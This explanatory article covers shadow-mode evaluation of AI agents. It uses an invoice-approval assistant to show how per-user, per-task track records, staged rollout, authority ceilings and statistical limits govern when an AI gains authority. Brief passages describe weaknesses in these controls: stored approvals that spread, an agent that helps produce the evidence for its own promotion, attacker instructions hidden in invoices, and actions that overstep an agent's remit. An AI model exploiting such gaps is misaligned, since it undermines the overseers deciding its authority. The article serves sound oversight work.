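# Shadow-mode evaluation of AI for new users and new task types

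## What shadow-mode evaluation is

Shadow-mode evaluation tests an AI system on live work while people continue to make the decisions. The AI produces a decision on each case as it arrives. Software logs that decision, but nobody acts on it, and the person deciding the case does not see it. Evaluators later compare the logged decisions with people's decisions and their outcomes. The method is most useful when the AI has no track record because it is about to serve a new user or take on a new type of task.

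Suppose an AI assistant has handled invoices for a manager named Brandt for a year. It checks each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, and approves the payment if all three match. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on AI agents in smaller companies, lists this check among the medium-difficulty jobs these firms could hand to an agent. The assistant has done well, so Ivers, who runs another department, wants to use it too, and Brandt would like it to start approving customers' refunds.

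The log has no record of the assistant doing what either request asks, though both sound like small extensions of something that already works. The assistant has made 1,900 decisions on Brandt's invoices (the figures in this example are invented) but none on Ivers's, whose department has other suppliers and may handle part-deliveries differently. It has also made no decisions on refunds, which go to customers because of complaints and may have no purchase order to check them against.

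| User | Approving invoices | Approving refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 1,900 decisions over 12 months; the AI may act | No decisions |
| Ivers | No decisions | No decisions |

Three of the four cells are empty, and nobody has even asked about the one at the bottom right.

The columns are task types, which are classes of actions similar enough in content and risk to share one record and one permission. The rows are users. A new user is any person, organisation or site, such as Ivers or a hospital, for which the AI has no record, even if it has done well for others. The cells hold track records. A track record is the set of decisions that a known version of the AI has logged for one user and one task type, together with their outcomes. An authorisation is a recorded grant that lets the AI's decisions take effect for a stated user and task type. The only authorisation in the table covers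 Brandt's invoices.

Deciding which tasks belong in the same column takes judgement. A £60 order of printer paper and a £60,000 lathe both arrive as invoices, but if a firm treats 1,900 paper orders as evidence of how the AI would handle the lathe invoice, its column is probably too wide.

The "known version" in the definition includes more than the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how software engineering changes when products contain AI, describes recovery from a bad release as restoring the whole configuration, since an older model may also need older data transformations and search indices. A record likewise describes a whole configuration, so if the vendor swaps the model in March, Brandt's 1,900 decisions describe the assistant as it was in February.

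### One invoice, step by step

Suppose the firm runs the assistant in shadow mode on Ivers's invoices. A furniture supplier bills Ivers £4,800 for 40 chairs. The purchase order is also for 40, but the delivery note lists 38.

Software copies all three documents to the assistant as they reach Ivers. Engineers call this traffic mirroring. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends it for agents, though it requires extra computing. The timing matters because if the software sent the copies in the evening, a credit note from the supplier might have arrived by then, and the assistant would be deciding an easier case than Ivers did.

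The assistant then decides. It would pay for 38 chairs, which comes to £4,560, and email the supplier about the other two.

Shadow mode depends on blocking side effects, meaning changes to the world outside the AI's own log, so neither the payment nor the email goes out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, defines the stage as having real inputs, no external writes and no irreversible actions. The simplest way to block side effects is to give the assistant credentials that can read the accounts but not change them. Koch and Wellbrock describe a "read-first" agent of this kind, which can search, compare and draft but cannot write anything back. Blocking also leaves the assistant's handling of a reply untested, because the supplier never receives the email.

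Next, the system saves the decision before anyone knows how the case will turn out. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to gradually giving automated workflows more autonomy, advises teams to save the prediction at the moment of decision and warns against reconstructing it from logs later. Besides the decision itself, "pay £4,560", the minimum record in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* includes an identifier for the case, the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, every tool call with its arguments and results, the permission checks, and any alert or human intervention. With these details, an evaluator can tell whether the assistant read the delivery note or reached 38 by luck.

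Ivers opens the same invoice without seeing the assistant's answer. Ivers has bought from this supplier for years, expects the last two chairs to arrive on Thursday as usual, and pays the full £4,800. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) sets out a procedure for clearing an AI for release in which a human decision counts only if the person made it without seeing the AI's. If Ivers had seen "pay £4,560" first, a match would be much weaker evidence, because Ivers might simply have gone along with it. The entry also needs to show that Ivers made the decision, since accounts departments have many rules that pay small bills without human review. GitHub recommends recording whether a later correction came from a person or an automated source.

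Last comes the comparison. £4,560 and £4,800 do not match, so the evaluator records a disagreement. Over many cases these entries yield the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the AI's decision matched the person's:

agreement rate = matching decisions ÷ all decisions compared

If 46 of Ivers's first 50 invoices match, the match rate is 92%. Amounts are easy to compare, but the email to the supplier is harder because two emails can ask for the same thing in different words. For such output, AWS recommends judging meaning instead of using exact-match tests.

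Mairittha and colleagues calculate the same fraction but call it a measure of autonomy, and they label every disagreement as a case that requires a human. The fraction alone doesn't justify that label. If the two chairs never arrive, the assistant was right and Ivers overpaid by £240, so the log needs to record outcomes as well as decisions. Their paper reports that one system scored 0.45 in its early attempts and 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering, above the target of 0.8. This is a single case study, and the paper doesn't give the number of decisions behind the score. Its procedure also combines shadow running with A/B testing, in which the AI acts on some of the cases.

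A plain count also gives a £240 disagreement the same weight as a £24,000 one. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines a fuller log for network controllers. Each entry records the time, the action the new system would have taken, the action the existing controller took, the predicted cost of each, and the difference between the two costs. Bista compares two programs, as is usual in software, where the incumbent is often the previous version. With Ivers's invoices, the incumbent is a person, who can be inconsistent from week to week.

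### The stages before and after

Shadow mode is one of several stages at which people can test an AI. These stages differ in who sees the AI's output and whose decision takes effect.

| Stage | Cases | Who sees the AI's output | Whose decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on past cases | Closed | Evaluators | Nobody's now; a person settled the case long ago |
| Shadow mode | Live | Evaluators, but not the person deciding | The person's |
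| Supervised trial | Live | The person responsible, before anything happens | The AI's, but only after a person has reviewed it |
| Release to a small share of cases | Live | Whoever receives the result, and the staff monitoring it | The AI's on that share, the person's on the rest |
| Full authorisation | Live | Whoever receives the result, and anyone checking samples | The AI's, within the terms of the grant |

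The firm could test the assistant on last year's invoices from Ivers's department in an afternoon, and it should. But archived invoices are cleaner than live ones, because by the time they are filed somebody has chased the missing delivery note and corrected the supplier's typing. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a medical review, lists what a silent run on live cases can also check: whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether the pattern of missing data changes in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system unworkable. Performance can also drop sharply on live cases. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants that had done well on earlier data but performed at the level of chance when it first ran on live patients.

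In a supervised trial, the AI's decisions can take effect only after a person has reviewed each one. Ivers would see "pay £4,560 and query two chairs" with a button to accept it. Koch and Wellbrock call this kind of agent "prepare-and-approve". The firm learns things it could not learn in shadow mode, such as how the supplier answers the email. However, Ivers has seen the AI's proposal, so the two decisions are no longer independent. A 97% agreement rate in a supervised trial is therefore a different measurement from a 97% rate in shadow mode, and a firm should not pool them.

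Releasing a system to a small share of live cases is usually called a canary release. The assistant might settle one in twenty of Ivers's invoices on its own while Ivers handles the rest, and the firm compares quality, speed and cost between the two groups. An A/B test splits the cases in a similar way, usually to measure the effect on the business. Bista calls shadow mode passive and A/B testing active, and wants the passive stage first for anything safety-critical. With the chairs, for example, an error under a canary release can reach the supplier before anyone has looked at it.

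Full authorisation removes the one-in-twenty limit, but it need not cover everything in the column. In Koch and Wellbrock's most independent pattern, an agent executes narrowly defined standard cases and passes every deviation to a person, so the 38 chairs would still go to Ivers. They also consider autonomous high-value payments an unsuitable place to start. A firm can make such a restriction permanent with an authority ceiling, which is the most the AI may ever be allowed under a grant, whatever its record shows. Ivers's firm might set the ceiling at £10,000 per invoice, and it would stay there even after ten thousand faultless payments. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard whose stages run from shadow through trial to production, includes a command for setting such a ceiling.

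A promotion moves the AI to a wider level of authority, and a demotion moves it to a narrower one. They need not be equally hard. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal for personal agents, lets reductions in authority take effect immediately, but its default mode for everyday work requires the agent to ask before its authority expands. If the assistant starts paying duplicate invoices on a Friday, Ivers can revoke its permission that afternoon without calling a meeting.

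The order of the five stages combines several sources. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* starts with replaying known failures, then moves through simulation, sandboxes (sealed copies of the working environment), deliberate attacks, shadow mode, canary release (use on a small share of cases) and monitoring. Bista's sequence is much the same. Neither has a separate stage for a supervised trial. The CHAP ladder does, but it has no separate canary stage. A person checks every case in a supervised trial but not in a canary release, so the trial carries less risk and comes first.

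Practice is looser than these schemes. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with machine-learning engineers, ten of whom described releasing models in stages. Their organisations usually had one to four stages, with varying names such as test, dev, canary, staging, shadow and A/B. The engineers did not regard shadow mode as a substitute for the other stages. One pointed out that an early stage does not give a good sample of how a model will behave in production.

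### Other names, and where the practice came from

In medicine, shadow-mode evaluation is usually called a silent trial. This is a prospective study in which the AI assesses patients as they come in, but the clinicians treating them do not see the result. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, give silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as synonyms. GitHub, however, uses "shadow evaluation" for a workflow that makes real changes to a stand-in target outside production, to test whether the changes go through correctly. GitHub calls a preview of what a workflow would do "staged", and maintainers may well look at the previewed proposals before acting. Because the term varies in this way, it is worth asking what a vendor means by a claim that a product has "passed shadow evaluation".

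Shadow-mode evaluation is unrelated to "shadow AI", which Krantz, Jonker and McGrath define in *What is shadow AI?* (2024) as employees' use of AI tools without the approval or oversight of the IT department. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of shadow AI in critical infrastructure, found that organisations cannot reliably monitor or reconstruct what the AI did. Shadow mode is close to the opposite, because a shadow-mode evaluation is useless without a record of what the AI did.

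In software, the practice goes back at least to May 2008, when Facebook (2008) described the "dark launch" of its chat feature, in which users' pages contacted the chat servers and simulated sending messages without showing anything on the screen. This tested whether the servers could handle 70 million users and involved no decisions to compare. In medicine, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting one.

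## Why newcomers and new task types start without authority

Ivers wants to use the invoice assistant, and Brandt wants it to handle refunds. The firm could switch it on for both immediately and monitor the results. Starting in shadow mode means giving up at least a few weeks of savings, so the delay needs a justification. The usual one is that success at one task is poor evidence of success at another, that a capable assistant still doesn't know how Ivers likes things done, and that an early mistake may be impossible to undo. This reasoning is supported mostly by argument and precedent. Existing measurements cover related questions, such as how permissions spread and how much freedom people give coding agents. None compares firms that began in shadow mode with firms that went live immediately.

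### One record for each kind of work

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sets out a strict version of the rule. Each action class (Jarmak's term for a task type) has its own record of what the AI proposed, what the reviewer did about it and what happened afterwards. Authority widens one step at a time within a class, and evidence from one class does not count towards authority in another.

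Jarmak gives the example of an agent that has restarted services hundreds of times without a problem, and whose next task is to rotate credentials. This means replacing the passwords and keys that programs use to reach one another. Another restart often fixes a failed one, but a mistake in rotating credentials can lock out the people who would have to repair it. Jarmak concludes that the successful restarts are no evidence of whether the agent can rotate credentials safely.

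An agent's record on restarts has some bearing on whether it should be trusted to rotate credentials, since hundreds of botched restarts would be a good reason to keep it away from credentials. But clean restarts never test the steps at which a rotation fails, and the firm needs to know how the agent handles those steps.

Keeping the records apart also prevents an arithmetical accident. Suppose the assistant handles invoices and refunds for two months (invented figures):

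| Month | Invoices right | Refunds right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| April | 86 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 90 of 100 |

The total is 90% in both months, but refunds have gone from nearly always right to mostly wrong. Jarmak warns that a combined rate can hold steady like this while its component rates move in opposite directions.

The rule has little empirical support, as Jarmak acknowledges. It rests on one practitioner's article and one controlled study. The study examined how well reviewers understand an agent's behaviour and did not test whether skill carries over from one action class to another.

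### Permissions that spread without a record

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command, and some let the user approve it permanently. The agent then stores a rule that may match far more than the command the user saw. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what eight production coding agents store after an approval, which later actions the stored rule matches, and how long the rule lasts.

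Four of the eight keep approvals that later tasks can reuse. For these, the researchers measured how far the approvals spread. They built up each system's stored approvals from harmless tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, and then checked the stored rules against other actions that had played no part in creating them. They counted only actions that would have needed approval in a fresh installation:

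exposure = actions the stored approvals now let through ÷ actions that needed approval at the start

| Agent | What a stored approval matches | Exposure after 64 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The root of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The opening part of the command line | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task, while Gemini CLI reached 12% after one and 44% after two. Codex and OpenCode had nearly the same result, even though OpenCode's rule is narrower as written, because the result also depends on how often people's later work repeats their earlier work.

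These figures count permissions, and an action that goes through without a prompt may be fine, but nobody has evaluated the agent on it. In the invoice firm, a manager might click "always allow" on a payment for printer paper and find that the click also covered the lathe and every refund. The agent would then have authority in the empty cells of the firm's table, where it has no record. Zhang and colleagues also found that leftover approvals made attacks on agents more likely to succeed.

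Narrower matching helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. A user may approve a command that runs a certain script, and the script's contents may be different a month later. Tying each approval to the current task prevents this, but it requires asking the user again for every new task, which stored approvals were supposed to avoid.

### What the assistant cannot know about a new user

Ivers paid the furniture supplier in full, but another manager would have held back the £240 for the missing chairs. An assistant can be good at reading invoices and still not know which kind of manager it is working for.

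Some evidence suggests that the same AI does better for some people than for others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success verified by hard evidence such as passing tests. For users of intermediate skill or better, the figure was 28–33%. The comparison controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Expertise depended on the task as well as the person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner.

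This support is indirect. Claude judged both expertise and success from transcripts. People also give Claude Code many instructions as it works, whereas an invoice assistant works mainly from documents, so its success may depend less on who uses it.

Jarmak also points out that when one person reviews a system's work, the resulting record measures the reviewer and the system together. In one of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the same error every time if it worked alone. If Brandt has been quietly fixing the cost code on each invoice before approving it, Ivers will inherit an assistant with a fault that Brandt's approvals have hidden.

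*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since people may click "yes" because they are tired of the question. This limits what the assistant could learn about a user's standards from approvals. The study interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about approving an agent's actions. Their answers depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. Shadow mode avoids approval fatigue because Ivers never sees a prompt.

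Usage data give a rough idea of how people hand over authority when no rule governs it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

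Most new users began with something like a supervised trial, though about one in five new-user sessions had no approval step. Some of the early caution comes from the product, which asks about every action by default. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. Session count is a crude measure of trust because it doesn't separate task types. Someone who grew comfortable with auto-approve over 300 sessions of fixing bugs may well leave it on when the agent first touches a customer database.

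### When nobody can undo the first mistake

If the firm could reverse every early error, it could learn by making them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, treats reversibility as one of the main grounds for deciding how much an agent may do. In its example of a reversible case, a coding agent saves changes to a source-control system, which keeps the earlier versions. Its irreversible example is an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process.

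The framework gives each agent two ratings from 1 to 5, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. The first sets an upper limit on the second. At allowed level 3, an agent may carry out a multi-step job if a person approves its actions, or if the company can reverse them or otherwise limit the damage. At level 4, people set the goals and constraints but no longer approve individual steps, and the agent may take irreversible actions. ExxonMobil rated one of its data-engineering agents as highly capable and deliberately gave it less freedom than that rating permitted. This single application shows that a company can use the scheme, but not that the scheme prevents accidents.

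Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message), and Claude classed only 0.8% as irreversible, for example an email to a customer. If that figure is right, the argument from irreversibility applies to a small part of what agents do. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, and nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Claude also classified the calls without seeing their later consequences.

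The share is also an average over work that people already give to agents. A firm just starting to use agents for refunds doesn't yet know which mistakes will be permanent. It can ask an overpaid customer to return the money, but it will find it harder to win back a customer who got an email wrongly accusing them of fraud.

### The ceiling a good record cannot raise

If the assistant does well on Ivers's invoices for a year, the firm might reasonably let it approve larger payments. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) accept this kind of gradual promotion, but only up to an authority ceiling that the user sets in advance.

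The mechanism is simple. Treat the ceiling as a set of permitted effects, B. At any time t the system proposes an active authority, and the authority that applies is the part of the proposal that lies inside B:

Pₜ = Pₜ(proposed) ∩ B

The ceiling on Ivers's invoices is £10,000. The firm might start the assistant at £500 and raise that to £5,000 after a good year. If the system then proposes £12,000 based on the record, the formula gives £10,000. The system may lower the active limit at any time without evidence, but it needs the evidence the grant specifies to raise it. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

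An agent's competence can't replace a ceiling on its authority. A good record suggests that the agent will use its authority well on cases like those it has seen. It doesn't show that the agent will resist instructions an attacker has hidden in an invoice, or that a newly added payment tool has the same limits as the old one. If the test results and error rates come from the same session that would gain authority from them, the agent also partly controls its own promotion, because it helped produce the evidence.

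Shadow mode addresses the second worry better than the first. The assistant doesn't keep the log or influence Ivers's decisions, so it has little opportunity to make its record look better than it is. But 1,900 ordinary invoices contain few attacks, perhaps none, so a 99% agreement rate on them is very weak evidence of what a determined fraudster could get the assistant to do.

Zhang and Zhang add a second safeguard, a list of changes that do not end a grant. Any other change ends it, even if the agent has stayed below its ceiling. A change of task alone can end the grant. When a coding agent moves from testing code on one machine to publishing it, its next action has much larger consequences, even though the model and its tools may be identical.

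The paper proves that an agent's effects stay within the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly bounds what each action can do. These conditions are hard to meet, and the paper includes no measurements. The proof also doesn't establish where to set the ceiling. Setting it too high gives little protection, while setting it too low repeatedly interrupts useful work.

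In the monograph, Jarmak reaches much the same conclusion and proposes a "permanent approval floor". A person must authorise every action that is irreversible or could do wide damage, however many routine successes the agent has had. In Jarmak's own systems, service restarts have standing approval, while deleting a branch of code needs fresh confirmation every time.

### Hospitals and banks

American hospitals already treat experienced clinicians as newcomers. A hospital grants each clinician privileges, which are permissions to provide particular kinds of care. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires a period of close evaluation for every new privilege. This requirement applies to new arrivals and to existing staff who ask to do something new, with "no exemption based on board certification, documented experience,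 or reputation".

The evidence must include the clinician's work at the hospital granting the privilege. If the clinician does too little there to judge, the hospital may add data from another hospital where the clinician holds the same privilege, but it must still have a process for collecting its own data. As an exception, OR Manager's *Editor's Note* reports that in rare situations where local data may be unavailable, the decision has to rely mainly on outside data.

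The rule is still in force. The Joint Commission (2024) standards required focused evaluation for "all initially requested privileges". Rewritten standards took effect on 1 January 2026. The Joint Commission (2025) called the revisions substantial but said they introduced no new concepts. Vargas (2026), in *Joint Commission Update 2026*, lists the requirement under its new number, MS.18.02.01.

Hospitals often fail to follow this rule. Two parts of it were among the ten most frequent medical-staff findings in the Joint Commission's 2025 surveys. According to Vargas, some files had no evidence of an evaluation, and some hospitals used a generic form unrelated to the privilege in question. A firm that keeps a separate record for each task type could easily end up with similarly empty or generic records.

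The precedent supports keeping separate, local records but not withholding authority, because the clinician treats patients throughout the evaluation, which begins the day the hospital grants the privilege. This is closer to full authorisation with heavy monitoring than to shadow mode. Hospitals have little choice, since a surgeon can't perform a hip replacement in shadow mode.

Banking offers a closer match. In December 2007, US regulators issued a joint rule under which the largest banks would use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against losses. Before relying on its models, each bank had to complete its own satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters. During the run, the bank calculated its requirement both ways, but the older rules still determined how much capital it had to hold. Regulators have since revised the capital rules, so the 2007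 text is a precedent for the method but not a guide to what banks must do today.

### What a shadow period costs

The most obvious objection to shadow mode is that, if the assistant is as good as it looks, every week of delay loses a week of savings. Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Models have improved since then, which makes the objection stronger. The delay also varies greatly with how often the task comes up. Ivers's department might produce 100 invoices in a month, but a firm that buys two lathes a year would wait years for a useful shadow record. For work that rare, it makes more sense to leave the decision with a person and use the AI for advice.

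Shadow mode leaves the workload of the person deciding unchanged, since Ivers would have processed the invoices anyway. The extra work falls on whoever compares the decisions. If 8 out of 100 invoices a month produce a disagreement and each disagreement takes ten minutes to sort out, that comes to 80 minutes a month, plus the cost of running the AI. The complaint that shadow mode does every job twice has more force for medical scans or legal contracts, where sorting out one disagreement could take an expert an afternoon.

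Skipping straight to a supervised trial saves some time immediately, but it relies on Ivers catching the errors. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's remit. A busy manager supervising an unfamiliar assistant may not do much better.

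Evidence from other users is harder to dismiss. If the assistant has done well in forty accounts departments, it would be odd to treat Ivers's as a complete unknown. The hospital rule suggests a sensible compromise, in which outside evidence can add to the local record but seldom replaces it. Results from the forty departments show that the assistant can read an invoice and match it to an order, but not what Ivers does about two missing chairs. Outside evidence could therefore justify a shorter shadow period, and how much shorter depends on the statistics of pooling across users.

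Some tasks probably don't need a shadow period. If the assistant files invoices into folders, and anyone can move a misfiled one back in seconds, the firm may as well let it start live on a limited number. The ExxonMobil framework allows this, and so does Jarmak's standing approval for restarts. The firm should still check that somebody will notice the mistakes, because nobody can move an invoice back until they have looked for it and found it missing.

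### One month of 100 cases

A small calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose a firm expects 100 cases next month, and each case that the AI handles live saves $5 of staff time. The firm thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is good, with an error rate of 1%, and a 10% chance that it is bad at this task, with an error rate of 20%. The expected error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

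or 2.9 errors in the month. Going live saves $500 and costs 2.9 times the price of an error. Shadowing saves nothing and, in this simple version, costs nothing.

| Cost of one error | Result if the AI is good | Result if the AI is bad | Average result of going live | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | +$300 | −$3,500 | −$80 | Shadow |
| $20 | +$480 | +$100 | +$442 | Live |

On average, going live breaks even when each error costs about $172. At $20, the firm comes out ahead even if the AI is bad, so nothing it could learn in shadow mode would make it regret going live that month. At $200, the AI will probably make money, and the average is negative only because of a one-in-ten chance of losing $3,500.

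Evidence from other users can change the one-in-ten estimate that the AI is bad. If good results in forty departments persuade the firm that the chance is 5%, the expected number of errors falls to 1.95, and going live gains $110 on average even if each error costs $200. Going live becomes worthwhile once the chance falls below about 8%. A modest amount of outside evidence could therefore be enough to justify it, provided that evidence is relevant to this user's cases.

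The calculation assumes that the firm learns equally valuable things from both options, so the value of learning cancels out. In practice, a live month shows how customers and suppliers react, while a shadow month gives the firm a person's independent decision on every case. The calculation also assumes that people make no errors. If staff get 1% of cases wrong, a good AI adds no errors, the expected number of extra errors drops to 1.9, and going live at $200 an error gains $120 instead of losing $80. Even if staff make no errors, the firm should go live if, once the evaluator's time is counted, shadowing costs over $80 more than checking live cases.

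The firm could also go live and switch off a bad AI after 20 cases instead of letting it handle all 100. At $200 an error, the expected loss with a bad AI falls from $3,500 to $700, and the average over good and bad AIs becomes a gain of $200. This is the best case for starting live under limits, since it assumes that the firm never switches off a good AI by mistake and that errors come to light immediately. If customers take two months to report a wrong refund, the firm will have no warning after 20 cases and will let the AI handle all 100.

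## How shadow records accumulate and how many cases are enough

A shadow record grows by one entry with each case. The number of entries needed to authorise the AI depends mainly on how rare its errors must be. The calculation is short, but it only works if an evaluator can recognise errors from the log.

### What an entry needs to contain

Once the case of the 40 chairs has closed, a complete entry might look like this:

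| Field | The chairs invoice |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant release 14, covering the model, prompt, tools and payment rules |
| Input | Invoice, purchase order and delivery note, as they arrived on Monday at 09:12 |
| AI's decision | Pay £4,560 and query two chairs (saved Monday, 09:13) |
| Person's decision | Ivers: pay £4,800, "rest due Thursday" (saved Monday, 11:40) |
| Outcome | Two chairs still missing after 30 days |
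| Correction | £240 credit from the supplier, entered by Ivers in person |

The times at which entries were saved prove that the assistant decided first, if nobody can change them afterwards. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe software for coding agents that makes such changes detectable. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents, a reference to the previous entry's fingerprint, and a signature made with a key that the operator holds. Anyone who changes an old entry leaves a mismatch that a later check will find. However, the software can't stop someone from switching the log off when the assistant is performing badly.

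The log should keep the input exactly as it arrived. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the example of an amount printed as "1.250,00 EUR", which software has to convert into an ordinary number. If the log keeps only the converted number, an evaluator can't tell whether a wrong payment came from misreading the page or from misplacing the decimal point. Lonkar also wants a reason recorded with each human decision. Ivers's note about Thursday is useful because it shows that Ivers was relying on something the assistant had never seen.

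Every case needs an entry, including those where the AI crashed or gave no answer. Jarmak warns that leaving out proposals that timed out makes a system look better than it is. If the assistant gets 90 invoices right and fails to answer another 10, its record is 90 out of 100. Passing those 10 to Ivers may be acceptable, but the firm should count them separately to know how much work Ivers will still have.

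Some entries stay unfinished for weeks. If customers take up to 60 days to complain about a wrong refund, and the firm handles five refunds a week, the latest 43 or so cases can't be marked right or wrong yet. Counting them as correct would understate the AI's error rate. Once an outcome is known, it should determine whether the AI made an error, because agreement with Ivers is a flawed measure.

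Taneja and Weber count runs that a person has approved, so their log measures the reviewer and the agent together, as Brandt's approvals did. A shadow log instead records the AI's decisions without anyone filtering them first.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the AI's true error rate is p and its cases are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on the next no more likely. The chance of n cases without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A higher error rate makes a clean record less likely, and at some value of p the chance falls to 5%. Solving for that value gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate:

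(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 cases, 3/n is close enough. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 complication-free operations can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

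| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Time needed at five cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2 weeks |
| 59 | 5.0% | 12 weeks |
| 250 | 1.2% | 50 weeks |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 60 weeks |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 11½ years |

Utah uses 250 cases as a threshold in its staged authorisation of AI prescription renewals. A busy accounts department could collect 299 cases in three months. For a task that comes up five times a week, such as refunds at a small firm, collecting that many would take over a year, and there would be too few cases to establish a 0.1% limit.

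Taneja and Weber apply this limit to a common rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. They point out that 25.9% is the highest failure rate those ten runs can't rule out. This figure is easy to mistake for the chance that the next run fails, which would be one in twelve, or about 8.3%, if every failure rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely at the start. They object that ten runs are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

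Requiring a clean record also fails many good AIs. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The firm can allow a few errors if it collects more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the testing of systems trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the same method gives 299, 473, 628 and 773 cases. These totals are valid only if the firm chooses one before it starts.

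### Forty users and twelve task types

Ten thousand shadow cases without an error put the upper limit on the AI's overall error rate at 0.03%. But a firm that grants authority separately for each of 40 users and 12 types of task has 480 combinations to evaluate. Spread evenly, the 10,000 cases leave about 21 for each combination, and 21 cases without an error give an upper limit of 13%. If the AI gets one case in ten wrong for some combination, there is still about an 11% chance that its 21 cases show no errors.

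Real work is not spread evenly across cells. If the busiest 48 cells get half of the cases, they have about 104 each and a limit just under 3%. The other 432 cells, where new users and new task types nearly always fall, have about 12 cases each and a limit of around 22%.

When a firm finds no errors, it can report the number of cases and an upper limit on the error rate, so that managers can see which zeros are strong evidence of a low error rate. *CAGE* (2026), a framework for authorising agents that use software tools, does this for each of 91 audit results with no errors. The limit is 1.3% for no errors in 300 episodes, 13.8% for none in 24 and 32.4% for none in 8. These limits are higher than the ones above because *CAGE* uses a slightly different formula.

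With hundreds of cells, a few will pass by luck. If every cell's error rate were exactly at the firm's limit, each would still have a 5% chance of a clean run, and the AI would be given authority it shouldn't have in about 24 of the 480. Taneja and Weber make the same calculation for 100 separate permissions and expect about five wrong promotions. These are worst-case figures, since most cells will probably be well under the limit or well over it. A firm can reduce the risk by requiring more than 95% confidence in each cell, but that takes more cases than the small cells have.

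Adding the limits together would also be a poor way to forecast total errors, because all 480 cells are very unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several cautious limits compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5%.

### Borrowing from other users

Records from the forty accounts departments that already use the assistant can fill part of the gap in Ivers's record. The usual way to include them is through a prior, a statement of which error rates seemed plausible before Ivers's first case. Suppose the assistant's error rates in those departments average 2%, with most between 0% and 5%. The distribution Beta(2, 98) describes that spread fairly well. Using it as the prior has the same effect as starting Ivers's record with 100 imaginary cases, two of them errors.

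Updating it takes only addition. After n real cases with r errors, the average of the new distribution is

(2 + r) ÷ (100 + n)

so 20 clean cases give 2 ÷ 120, or 1.7%. If the firm ignores the other departments and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the same 20 cases give 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5%.

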